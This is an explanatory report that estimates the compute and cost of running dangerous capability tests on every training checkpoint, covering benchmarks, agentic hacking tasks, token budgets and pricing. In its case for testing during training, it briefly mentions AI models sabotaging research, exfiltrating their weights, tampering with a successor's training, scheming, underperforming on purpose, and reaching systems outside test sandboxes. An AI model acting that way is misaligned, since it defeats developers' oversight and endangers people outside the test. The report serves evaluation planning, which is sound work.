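# The compute and engineering cost of running dangerous capability evaluations on every training checkpoint

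## What would be tested, and why during training

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as a cyberattack or work on a biological weapon. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these tests from alignment evaluations, which measure whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. The paper focuses on very large harms, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

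Outside testers have mostly examined models shortly before release. But developers save copies of a model throughout training, and in principle they could run the same tests on every copy. No published study estimates the cost of doing this at one of the few companies that train the most capable models. Any estimate has to start from what these copies are and which tests a developer could run on them.

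### Checkpoints and the stages of training

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts in small updates called steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training.

Most checkpoints are saved so that training can resume after a hardware failure. A large training run uses hundreds or thousands of processors (GPUs) working in lockstep, and a single faulty one can halt the whole run, which then restarts from the last checkpoint. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in the 54 days it spent pretraining its Llama 3 405B model, according to Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). Lablup also reported that monitoring detected 523 checkpoint saves in 55 days on a 504-GPU cluster it helped operate during the training of a 102-billion-parameter model. In the main phase of training, the typical gap between saves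 was about 2 hours 13 minutes, and each save took roughly 18 seconds.

The standard formula for the interval between checkpoints that wastes the least time is T = √(2δM), where δ is the time one save takes and M is the average time between failures. With Lablup's figures of 18 seconds and 56.2 hours, it gives about 45 minutes, a third of the interval the run actually used. The formula does not depend on the model's abilities. A bigger cluster fails more often, so its operators have reason to save more often, and the number of checkpoints rises even if the model is learning no faster.

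Checkpoints also let engineers go back when training goes wrong. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a run that becomes unstable after 10,000 steps, which engineers can restart from the copy saved at that point. For this purpose the training team kept copies of only the weights, which take an eighth of the memory of a full checkpoint because they leave out the working state of the training algorithm. An evaluation needs only the weights, so it can use these smaller copies.

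Developers don't keep every checkpoint they save. By default, OLMo-core, an open-source library for training language models, saves a permanent checkpoint every 250 steps (*Source code for olmo_core.train.callbacks.checkpointer*). An optional setting adds temporary checkpoints, which the software deletes as newer ones arrive. "Every checkpoint" could therefore mean several hundred recovery copies, or the much smaller number that somebody had a reason to keep.

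What a test can reveal also depends on the checkpoint's stage of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. It can then continue a passage but has had little practice at following instructions. Developers provide that practice in post-training. They tune the model on examples of good responses, then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and the training software adjusts the weights to favour whatever earned a reward. Most practice at long, multi-step tasks comes in this stage.

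A low score from a pretraining checkpoint might mean that the model lacks the knowledge being tested, or that it has not yet been trained to answer questions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a survey of practice from an industry body of AI developers, warns that a benchmark may not be informative on an early-stage model before fine-tuning. To find out why a checkpoint scored low, testers would have to fine-tune it first. Fine-tuning is one part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its best performance.

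RL checkpoints mostly avoid this difficulty because they already behave more like the eventual product. But they may have learned to refuse questions about pathogens, in which case they will score badly whatever they know, so some developers maintain versions with fewer refusals purely for testing. Either kind of checkpoint may therefore need extra work before its score is informative.

### Three kinds of evaluation

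The simplest tests are fixed sets of questions, and a program checks the model's answers against a key. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, for example, covers knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security that a malicious actor might want. Another set contains practical troubleshooting problems in virology and includes medical professionals' scores for comparison. These tests are quick but give indirect evidence, because growing a virus takes much more than knowing facts about it.

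Perplexity, an even lighter measure, captures how well a model predicts the next token in a body of text, such as a collection of biology papers. Developers can track it continuously, even on pretraining checkpoints that cannot yet answer questions.

Agentic tasks require the model to act over many steps, using tools such as a command line. Software around the model, called a scaffold, passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. In cybersecurity, the usual example is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof that it got in. The model works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from reaching outside systems. Other agentic tasks give the model a problem in AI research engineering and compare its result with what human experts achieved. The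 Frontier Model Forum cautions that capture-the-flag exercises cover only limited aspects of real attacks. They are still much closer to the harm in question than a quiz is.

The remaining kind of evaluation needs people. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model for ways to get dangerous help out of it. In an uplift trial, researchers give one group of novices access to the model and another group only ordinary online resources, then compare how well the two groups carry out technical steps relevant to a task such as engineering a pathogen. These trials give the most direct evidence about misuse, but the Forum judges them so resource-intensive that running one for every model may not be feasible, let alone one for every checkpoint. It suggests using them periodically to gauge the general level of risk.

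Question sets can run unattended, and tools for this already exist. LMMS-Engine's *Asynchronous Checkpoint Evaluation During Training* describes an open-source tool that submits a benchmark job to a separate server each time the training software saves a checkpoint, polls the server for results, and records each score against its training step. Its examples use ordinary image-understanding benchmarks, but the same mechanism would work for questions about pathogens. Agentic tasks can also run unattended, as long as a program can check whether the model succeeded and the sandbox contains the model.

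Human trials and expert review cannot keep up with this pace. The Forum estimates that developers can finish an assessment built mostly on automated benchmarks within days, while a fuller one, with manual tests, expert review and further elicitation, takes a few days to a couple of weeks. In two weeks, a run like the one Lablup monitored would save about 150 more checkpoints. Developers can therefore test every checkpoint only with question sets and agentic tasks, and must limit expert work to a few chosen points in training.

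### The case for testing before training ends

Shevlane and colleagues proposed in 2023 that researchers run evaluations for extreme risks "at regular intervals" during a frontier training run, without fixing the interval. They also wanted earlier tests on previous and experimental models, which might give warning of what the new model would be able to do. Testing during the run, rather than afterwards, lets the developer pause it, alter the data or the training tasks, or settle for a smaller model. A pause could leave expensive processors idle, but Shevlane and colleagues expect a well-run developer to have other useful projects ready for them.

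Another argument for testing during training is that a model can cause harm before it is released. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by the evaluation organisation METR, describes how. Somebody could steal the weights, or employees could misuse an unreleased model. A model working inside the company might also pursue unintended goals, sabotaging research or copying its own weights out, and this could happen even during training. A test just before release would come too late to prevent these harms.

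METR points out that a company can end the risk from public or internal use of a model by stopping that use, but that the weights can still be stolen once they exist, even if no further training takes place. The minimum METR asks for, however, is a test before widespread internal use, which one well-timed evaluation would satisfy.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint come too late. Apollo, which specialises in detecting deceptive behaviour in AI models, argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a developer is using a model internally, often long before release. For example, a misaligned model might tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo also argues that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model, and that some models can recognise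 when they are being evaluated. In the summer of 2026, models under safety testing reached computer systems outside their test environments, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* and OpenAI itself. Apollo claims that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the best-known of these cases, because it arose much earlier in development.

This evidence supports learning sooner what a model can do. But it also means that an agentic hacking test is itself a moment of exposure, and testing hundreds of checkpoints would create more such moments.

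Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) gives a further argument for testing during training, but it applies less well to dangerous capabilities. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A tendency to scheme might appear partway through post-training and then no longer be visible in the final checkpoint. Apollo says it is very uncertain that this happens, and it has a stake in the answer because it intends to carry out such assessments itself. By contrast, an ability such as writing working exploits usually grows as training continues, and a good test of the final model would normally find it. Testing earlier gives more time to respond, but it would reveal an ability hidden in the final checkpoint only if the model had learned to underperform on purpose.

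The same piece argues that tests before release hold up the release, whereas tests on intermediate checkpoints can run alongside training. This matters to testers, some of whom told Axios that they now get days with a model where they once had weeks. Testing during training avoids the delay but takes just as much compute, and the processors running the tests are still unavailable for other work.

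Not every danger calls for early testing, either. The Frontier Model Forum points out that misuse by people with few resources generally becomes a serious concern only once a model is widely available, so a developer can leave those tests until closer to release. It gives more urgency to autonomous action, deception, and abilities that would be dangerous if sophisticated attackers stole the weights, as they might. On that reasoning, the suite (the full set of tasks run on one checkpoint) could be narrower in the middle of training than at the end, and could include hacking and autonomy tasks but omit trials with biology novices.

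The proposals also do not ask for a test at every checkpoint. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, recommends testing at points across a model's life when risk is likely to have risen meaningfully, such as when a model in training beats the previous best scores on general benchmarks. The Forum describes developers who track light indicators throughout training and start thorough testing when those indicators rise sharply. Some companies space their tests by effective compute, a measure of training effort adjusted for better algorithms.

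Outside evaluators are only now gaining access to models in training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that the heads of frontier companies have committed to hosting independent evaluators with access like that of employees. In November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work within OpenAI for four months, examining models during training, evaluation and internal use. The pilot concerns alignment, however, and repeated testing for dangerous capabilities is still largely left to developers.

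### What sets the inference bill

Automated evaluations use a lot of inference (running a model, as opposed to training it), and four quantities determine how much.

The compute needed for testing depends on the number of tasks in the suite, the number of attempts at each task, the number of tokens the model reads and writes in each attempt, and the number of checkpoints tested. Most serious testing requires more than one attempt per task because the same model can fail a task once and solve it the next time. A multiple-choice answer may need very few tokens, while an agentic task can run for hundreds of steps, so testers set a token budget, the most that the model may use before the attempt ends.

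The compute required is the product of the number of tasks, attempts per task, tokens per attempt and checkpoints, so adding tasks to get a more reliable score adds compute for every attempt at every checkpoint. The people choosing these numbers may also have different aims. Evaluators want enough tasks, attempts and tokens to trust a result, while the spacing of checkpoints often depends on how frequently the hardware fails.

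## Evaluation compute as a share of training compute

Over a whole training run, the number of tokens a model has to process in tests is the product of those four quantities:

evaluation tokens = tasks × attempts × tokens per attempt × checkpoints

To compare that total with training compute, a developer has to express both in the same unit, usually the operation (a single multiplication or addition). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations required to train a model. Evaluation compute is the number of operations used to test it.

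### From tokens to operations

To process a token, a model turns it into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by its weights, layer after layer, adding up the products. Engineers call this a forward pass. Each weight is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model that uses N weights on each token performs about 2N operations per token. A model under test runs only forward passes, both to read the task and to write an answer.

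Pretraining takes more work. After each forward pass, the training software goes backwards through the layers to find out how a small change in each weight would alter the model's error. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, or 4N per token, so pretraining costs about 6N per token in all. If E is the number of evaluation tokens over the whole run and D is the number of pretraining tokens, then

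share ≈ (2N × E) ÷ (6N × D) = E ÷ 3D

The parameter count N cancels out of the ratio of evaluation compute to training compute because the developer trains and tests the same model. Testing takes about a third as much compute per token as pretraining.

The 2N and 6N rules of thumb include only the multiplications by weights and leave out attention, the step in which the model compares each new token with the earlier ones. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer, so 2N somewhat understates the compute needed for agentic tasks with long transcripts.

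An illustrative suite of 100 agentic tasks, with ten attempts at each and 10 million tokens per attempt, would use 10 billion tokens per checkpoint. The figure of 10 million is an assumption, and measured budgets vary widely. Training takes about 6N operations per token, where N is the number of weights the model uses on each token. If N is 200 billion and pretraining uses 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the model is pretrained on about 42 trillion tokens. Running the model takes about a third as many operations per token as training it, so evaluating one checkpoint would use about 10 billion ÷ (3 × 42 trillion), or 0.008%, of pretraining compute.

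At that rate, testing 125 checkpoints would use 1% as much compute as pretraining, and testing 1,000 would use 8%. If the token budget also rose tenfold, to 100 million tokens per attempt, the share would rise to 80%.

Question sets use far fewer tokens than the agentic suite. With 1,000 questions, ten attempts at each and 1,000 tokens per attempt, testing one checkpoint takes 10 million tokens. Testing all 1,000 checkpoints would take 10 billion tokens, as many as running the agentic suite once.

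### Reinforcement learning

The calculation changes in RL because the model generates its own training text. Writing out an attempt, known as a rollout, costs about 2N operations per token. The software then trains on the rollout with a forward and a backward pass, for another 6N. Each rollout token therefore costs about 8N. With R for the number of rollout tokens,

share ≈ (2N × E) ÷ (8N × R) = E ÷ 4R

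If the developer tests 100 checkpoints during RL at 10 billion tokens each, testing takes 1 trillion tokens in total. If the RL stage produces 10 trillion rollout tokens, testing uses 2.5% as much compute as RL. The 10 trillion figure is also an assumption, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

This share depends on how the developer uses the rollouts. If the software discards half of them and trains on the rest, compute averages 5N per rollout token and the share rises to 4%. If it trains on every rollout twice, compute is 14N per token and the share falls to 1.4%.

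The grader already scores every rollout, so a developer can track success rates on the training tasks without extra compute. But the model has practised those tasks, so the developer still needs separate ones to measure a dangerous ability cleanly. E counts only these separate tasks.

For a run with both stages, the two formulas combine into E ÷ (3D + 4R). Combining the two examples gives 11 trillion evaluation tokens over a denominator of 165 trillion, or 6.7%. Training in this combined example takes 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about a quarter of them in RL.

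The amount of RL in real training runs has changed quickly. In 2024 Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning compute at around 1% of pretraining compute in most cases and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, and recommended not counting it. That advice is now outdated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI compute, estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, and expects OpenAI to return to bigger runs once it can productively scale post-training.

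### What bends the estimate

The largest correction for agentic tasks comes from rereading, because an agent processes the whole transcript so far at each step. Suppose an attempt lasts 100 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens. The agent processes 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second, and so on, for a total of about 10 million, although the finished transcript is only 200,000 tokens long.

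In practice, the software caches intermediate results for text the model has already processed, so rereading a token takes a small fraction of the compute needed to process a new one. If that fraction is a tenth, the whole attempt takes as much compute as about 1.2 million new tokens, and the illustrative 8% for 1,000 checkpoints falls to about 1%. A figure like "10 million tokens per attempt" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tokens were new. The same applies to R, since rollouts on agentic tasks involve just as much rereading.

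In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the weights sit in separate blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. N should therefore count only the weights a token uses, its active parameters. The formula E ÷ 3D is unaffected, since the saving applies to training and testing alike. Counting all the weights causes an error when someone starts from a known training compute and a published model size. If the 200 billion active weights in the example were an eighth of a model with 1.6 trillion in total, using the larger number would overstate the compute used for testing by a factor of eight.

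A developer also pays for processor time, and a processor performs fewer useful operations per hour when a model generates text than when it is pretrained. In pretraining, the model processes whole passages at once, which keeps the chip busy. When it generates text, it must finish each token before starting the next, and the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that processors reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5–20% in RL, because RL consists largely of inference. Their appendix uses an even lower range for RL, 1–10%.

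If processors reach 25% of peak speed in pretraining and 10% in testing, the illustrative pretraining run takes about 56 million processor-hours on the chips Denain and Wu use for their estimates, and testing one checkpoint takes about 11,000. At $2 an hour, which is within their price range, pretraining costs about $112 million and each test about $22,000. A thousand tests therefore cost 20% as much as pretraining, compared with 8% by operation count. If the processors reached only 3% of peak speed in testing, a thousand tests would cost about two-thirds as much as pretraining.

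The gap is narrower in RL because RL training also involves a lot of slow text generation. The table compares the two measures. Every row is calculated from the assumptions above, with utilisation of 25% for training passes and 10% for generating text or running tests.

| Illustrative case | Evaluation tokens | Share of operations | Share of processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set, 1,000 pretraining checkpoints | 10 billion | 0.008% | 0.02% |
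| Agentic suite, one pretraining checkpoint | 10 billion | 0.008% | 0.02% |
| Agentic suite, 1,000 pretraining checkpoints | 10 trillion | 8% | 20% |
| The same, with most tokens cached | 10 trillion | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| The same, all tokens new, ten times the token budget | 100 trillion | 80% | 200% |
| Agentic suite, 100 RL checkpoints | 1 trillion | 2.5% | 4.5% |

Suppose checkpoints appear every 2 hours 13 minutes, as in the run that Lablup monitored, and pretraining lasts 90 days. Training would use about 26,000 processors, and the 20% for evaluation would be about 5,000 more, running tests day and night to keep up.

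The formula leaves out costs that don't come from the tested model's tokens, such as grading by a second model when a program can't check the answer. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a Hugging Face article, gives figures for PaperBench, a benchmark in which an agent tries to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. One pass with OpenAI's o1 cost about $8,000, and grading by a smaller model added $1,320, about a sixth as much. Grading with o1 itself would have cost around $830 per paper, or $16,600 for the set, about twice as much as the attempts.

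Some tasks also need their own processors. RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering problems, gives the agent up to eight hours on one to six H100 chips in each of seven environments, so a single pass takes 56 to 336 chip-hours. Ten passes at each of 1,000 checkpoints would add between 1% and 6% to the processor time of the illustrative pretraining run, not counting the compute for the model's own tokens. Caching doesn't reduce this added time, because the agent is using the chips to train other models.

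Using a second model to monitor each transcript for signs that the agent is cheating or trying to leave its sandbox takes additional compute. An overhead of 20%, for instance, would raise evaluation's share of training compute from 8% to 9.6%.

### How much compute frontier training uses

Evaluation's share of training compute depends on the size of the training run, which AI companies usually keep secret for competitive reasons. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed more than usual. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reported that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, the figure that drew the most attention.

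Anthropic said that most of its Claude models in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that these included some of the models that had advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute. The total includes post-training and RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post.

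When the training compute is known but the number of training tokens is not, the share spent on testing is 2N × E divided by the training compute. An upper limit on training compute therefore gives a lower limit on the share. N, the number of active parameters, must still be estimated. In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov suggested that Anthropic's Opus 4 models might have about 450 billion active parameters. If so, testing one checkpoint with the illustrative 10-billion-token suite would take 0.009% of the compute of a 10²⁶-operation training run, close to the 0.008% in the worked example. The share would be higher for a smaller run.

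How much higher the share is depends on whether the model shrinks along with the run. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes the study of scaling laws as mainly about how to divide scarce compute between model size and data. A common rule is to grow the two in proportion, so N rises with the square root of training compute. A run of 10²⁵ operations, a fifth the size of the example, would then use a model with about 90 billion active weights. Testing 1,000 of that model's checkpoints with the same suite would take 18% of the training operations instead of 8%.

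The number of tasks and attempts in an evaluation suite depends on the ability being tested and how sure the developer wants to be of the result, so a smaller training run doesn't allow a smaller suite. McCandlish credits much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, which let developers reach the same level with fewer operations. If that continues, dangerous abilities will appear in smaller training runs, and the same tests will use more compute relative to training. Consistent with this trend, Anthropic has recommended since June that the training-compute threshold for regulating models from large developers be ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations.

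### Whether evaluation is a rounding error

The Hugging Face article says that evaluation "still looks like a rounding error" for frontier language models, which it assumes cost $50 million to $100 million to train. This claim is about running a benchmark on a finished model, and the article's own figures support it. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that runs agents on coding, web, science and customer-service tasks, spent about $40,000 to test nine models once on each of nine benchmarks, or about $4,400 per model. Running every benchmark eight times, which the article suggests for a credible result, would bring the cost to $36,000 per model, or 0.04–0.07% of the training cost.

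For 1,000 checkpoints, though, that comes to $36 million, or 36–71% of the training cost. A developer would pay less, because the leaderboard's costs are based on public prices, which include a profit. Epoch AI cites reporting that put Anthropic's gross margin at 40% in 2025, and subtracting that leaves 21–43%. This is only a rough guide to the cost of a dangerous capability suite, because the benchmarks are general-purpose and the nine models include cheap ones. Still, the low end is close to the 20% that the formula gives for processor time, and the two estimates share almost nothing except the number of checkpoints.

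According to the article, evaluating small models can use more compute than any other part of their development. It gives the example of the Pythia models, for which testing all the checkpoints may take more compute than pretraining.

Even 20% of a training run may be a small part of what a frontier laboratory spends. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs, which produce released models, made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024. The figures for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. Most of the remainder went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The error bars are wide, but final runs were a minority of R&D compute spending at all three companies. If testing every checkpoint added 20% to the cost of each final run, the testing would equal between 1.9% and 4.5% of R&D compute spending.

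Evaluation's share is even smaller when measured against total spending. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The illustrative $22 million for 1,000 tests would be about 0.2% of that. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that serving Claude users accounted for less than a third of the $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of the year.

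A safety team might not be able to get this much compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the division of compute among the things the public should be able to track, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports the first figures. Safety work used about 6% of the company's AI R&D compute in the week of 13–20 July 2026. Tests that used 1.9–4.5% of R&D compute would take between a third and three-quarters of that allocation, which suggests that safety teams would not consider them a minor use of compute. The comparison is rough because it combines one company's safety allocation with other companies' training shares and relies on a single week.

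Nobody outside the companies can check this share directly, because published breakdowns do not show evaluation separately. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every workload with its processor-hours, model and data, and publish a regular summary for auditors to verify. Their hypothetical example summary gives 64% of compute to R&D that improves capabilities, 19% to serving customers and 4% to other R&D. It groups evaluations with coding agents and RL rollouts under internal inference. Such a summary would not show how much compute evaluations use, but a company that kept these logs could calculate it exactly.

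With ten times the token budget and no caching, testing would use twice as much processor time as pretraining. On Denain and Wu's figures, that would be 19–45% of all R&D compute, several times Anthropic's whole safety allocation. These estimates cover only final runs. Developers also save checkpoints of experimental and unreleased models, which the 9.6–22.6% excludes, and testing those too would take more compute.

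## What one attempt and one full suite cost

Companies that sell access to models charge much less for input the model has already processed, so the price of an agentic attempt depends on how much of its input is repeated.

### One attempt, step by step

In a capture-the-flag attempt, the scaffold sends the model its instructions, a description of its tools and the task. The model then writes one command after another, such as a scan of the target machine, until it submits the hidden text, gives up or reaches its token limit. A program checks the submission.

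Suppose an attempt takes 100 steps. At each step the model reads 4,000 tokens of new results, writes 1,000 tokens and rereads an average of 95,000 tokens of earlier transcript. The attempt uses 10 million tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5 at $5 per million input tokens, $25 per million output tokens and $0.50 per million tokens reread from the cache.

| Tokens | Amount | Cost with caching | Cost without caching |
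|---|---|---|---|
| Reread input | 9.5 million | $4.75 | $47.50 |
| New input | 0.4 million | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Output | 0.1 million | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Total | 10 million | $9.25 | $52.00 |

The assumed token split is close to that of at least one real project. Konrad's *Cost Rollup* itemises the tokens used when one agent coordinated 58 others on a large project. Its figures imply that about 94% of the tokens were cache reads, 5% new input and 1% output. This was one developer's project, not a safety test, but it also involved long chains of tool use.

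Konrad's bill also included a charge for storing text in the cache, which the table leaves out. Storage costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price if the text is to last five minutes and twice that price if it is to last an hour. For the 0.4 million new tokens in the example, this adds 50 cents or $2, respectively.

The five-minute limit matters more than the surcharge. If a command takes six minutes, the stored transcript expires and the next step has to process all of it again. At 95,000 tokens, that costs about 59 cents, compared with 5 cents for a cache read. Ten lapses would raise the price of the attempt from $9.25 to nearly $15. AISI's *Model Concurrency*, part of the documentation for the British institute's testing software, warns that even when nothing in the task is slow, running many attempts over too few connections can stretch the gap between one attempt's requests past five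 minutes.

Rereading also gets more expensive as the transcript grows. In the example, each step costs 4.5 cents for new input and output, and rereading costs more than that once the transcript passes 90,000 tokens. The transcript would grow to about 500,000 tokens by the last step if the scaffold never shortened it, and the model would reread about 25 million tokens in total, for $12.40. Alderson's *Watch out for cache read costs* works through a similar 100-step run on Opus 5, with an average transcript of about 330,000 tokens, and gets $16.31 for cache reads alone. This is one reason scaffolds for long tasks use compaction, in which the model replaces the older part of the transcript with a summary.

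Newer prices favour long attempts even more. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 for input, $20 for output and $0.20 for cache reads, so the same attempt would cost $5.50. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives prices of $8, $40 and $0.20 for the company's most capable generally available model. The attempt would cost $9.10 on that model, slightly less than on Opus 5, although new input and output both cost 60% more.

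List prices probably overstate a developer's own costs most for cache reads. Alderson estimates that the price of cache reads on Opus 5 works out to about 50 cents to store a gigabyte for an hour, while Amazon rents out the same amount of memory for well under one cent. Alderson acknowledges that this comparison leaves out other costs, such as the networking that brings stored text to the right processor. Still, it suggests that the true cost of a heavily cached attempt is some way below $9.25. The developer gets this saving only if it runs each checkpoint on serving software that caches as well as its commercial system does.

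### Output and grading

Total tokens are a poor guide to price when the mix of token types changes. The question set from the earlier worked example also uses 10 million tokens. If 80% of them are output, because the model reasons before it answers, the set costs $210 at Opus 5 prices, 23 times as much as the agentic attempt. Anthropic takes 50% off requests that can wait in a batch, which would cut the price to $105. The discount is hard to use for agentic tasks, because each step has to wait for the result of the one before.

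Reasoning can change the price of agentic attempts in the same way, since providers bill it as output. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed each model up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per request in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Using the full allowance at all 100 steps would add $40. Models rarely need that much to choose a command, but a checkpoint that has recently learned to reason at length could cost several times as much to test as an earlier one.

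A token budget may not cover grading by a second model. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, has physician-written criteria for each conversation, and McFadyen and colleagues had a small model judge each criterion separately. Their token budgets exclude the judge's tokens, so an evaluator who copies a budget has to add tokens for grading.

PaperBench is expensive to grade because its marking scheme has 8,316 individual criteria for 20 papers. OpenAI also made a cheaper version in which the agent writes the code but nobody runs it, so it no longer tests whether the code reproduces the results. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, this version halves the cost of the attempts to about $4,000 and cuts grading from $66 to $10 per paper.

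### Whether token budgets count cached text

A budget of 10 or 50 million tokens is much smaller than it sounds if it counts the text a model rereads. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, say their budgets cover all input, output and reasoning tokens. They ran the main experiment in Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software. By default, Inspect counts every token towards the limit, according to AISI's *Setting Limits*, and it measures input as the full prompt, including the cached part.

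AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At Opus 5 prices, 50 million tokens would cost $46 with the example's split and $260 without caching. A maximum under $60 makes sense only if most of the 50 million tokens were cached.

So a 50-million-token budget allows for about 2.5 million tokens of new text and output. If a cached token takes a tenth of the compute of a new one, as assumed earlier, the whole budget takes as much compute as about 7 million new tokens.

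A small token budget therefore also runs out sooner than you might expect. In the 100-step example, where each step adds 5,000 tokens to the transcript, a budget of 2.5 million tokens would last about 30 steps. With compaction, 50 million would last about 500. Inspect also lets testers limit an attempt by dollars, or by a weighted count in which input tokens count for a tenth. Both limits track the cost of an attempt more closely than a raw token limit does.

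### How the budget changes the result

When an attempt reaches its limit, Inspect stops it and scores whatever the model has produced, nearly always as a failure. The score doesn't show whether the model was stuck or close to the answer.

Older models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and stopped making progress early, so a larger budget mostly added wasted steps. To test whether this was still true, AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, gave models released up to November 2025 much larger budgets than usual (50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 steps at Irregular) on their private hacking tasks. The newer models kept solving more tasks as the budget grew, while the older ones gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

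In AISI's tests, the success rate rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens takes a little over four doublings. The last one, from 25 million to 50 million, adds as many tokens as the attempt had used up to that point. Whether the larger budget is worthwhile depends on what the score is for. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, which could put it over a threshold in a developer's safety policy.

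AISI followed this later in 2026 with a larger study, *More compute, more capability*, which estimated each model's time horizon on AISI's hacking tasks. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. At the frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. One recent model's estimate rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

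The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation beyond anything the models attempted, since UK AISI reports that the longest task in its hacking suite takes a person 12 hours. Two of the newest models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens. A larger token budget on this suite would reveal little more about models this strong. Evaluating them requires longer tasks, which take more tokens anyway.

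#### Tokens and task length

AISI also compared the length of a task with the tokens needed to solve it. For 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, it took the cheapest successful attempt by any model and plotted its tokens against the time a skilled person would need. The points roughly follow a power law:

tokens ∝ (human time)^α, with α between about 0.7 and 1.0

If the exponent α is 1.0, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times the tokens. If it is 0.7, the task needs five times as many. AISI gives thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These round numbers rise faster than the fitted curve, on which going from a minute to an hour multiplies the tokens by between 18 and 60, rather than a thousand. The exponent is therefore safer to use in calculations than the examples.

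These are the cheapest successes, so a budget set at that level would cut off most attempts that would eventually have worked. The spread around the trend is also wide, and AISI has tested the trend only on hacking and software tasks.

Even so, the relationship explains why a fixed token budget fails first on the longest tasks, which matter most for judging danger. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, takes an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens.

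It also means that the cost of a good test rises as models improve. AISI earlier estimated that time horizons on its hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or nearly sixfold a year. If the suite kept pace, the tokens needed for its longest tasks would grow by a factor of 3.5 to 6 each year. Newer models partly offset this, because they often need fewer tokens for tasks that older models could already solve.

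#### Why newer models gain the most

McFadyen and colleagues split the gains into which tasks a model can solve at all, how consistently it solves them, and how many tokens it needs. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five general benchmarks, and reused AISI's results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. Newer models improved mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more often. Token savings were less consistent.

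A small budget therefore hides much of a new model's improvement. AISI found that over the past year, frontier models' time horizon grew about 60% faster when measured at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If a later checkpoint has learned to sustain a long attack but the test stops every attempt after 30 steps, a developer could see similar scores for the earlier and later checkpoints.

Running more short attempts doesn't fully make up for this. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. On the three benchmarks where the model works in a persistent environment, the ten short attempts did better only when the total budget was near the largest tested, and the newest models gained the least from splitting the budget.

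#### Where extra tokens buy little

The gains vary greatly by type of task. The table shows the average improvement when McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from the top of the range typical of published evaluations.

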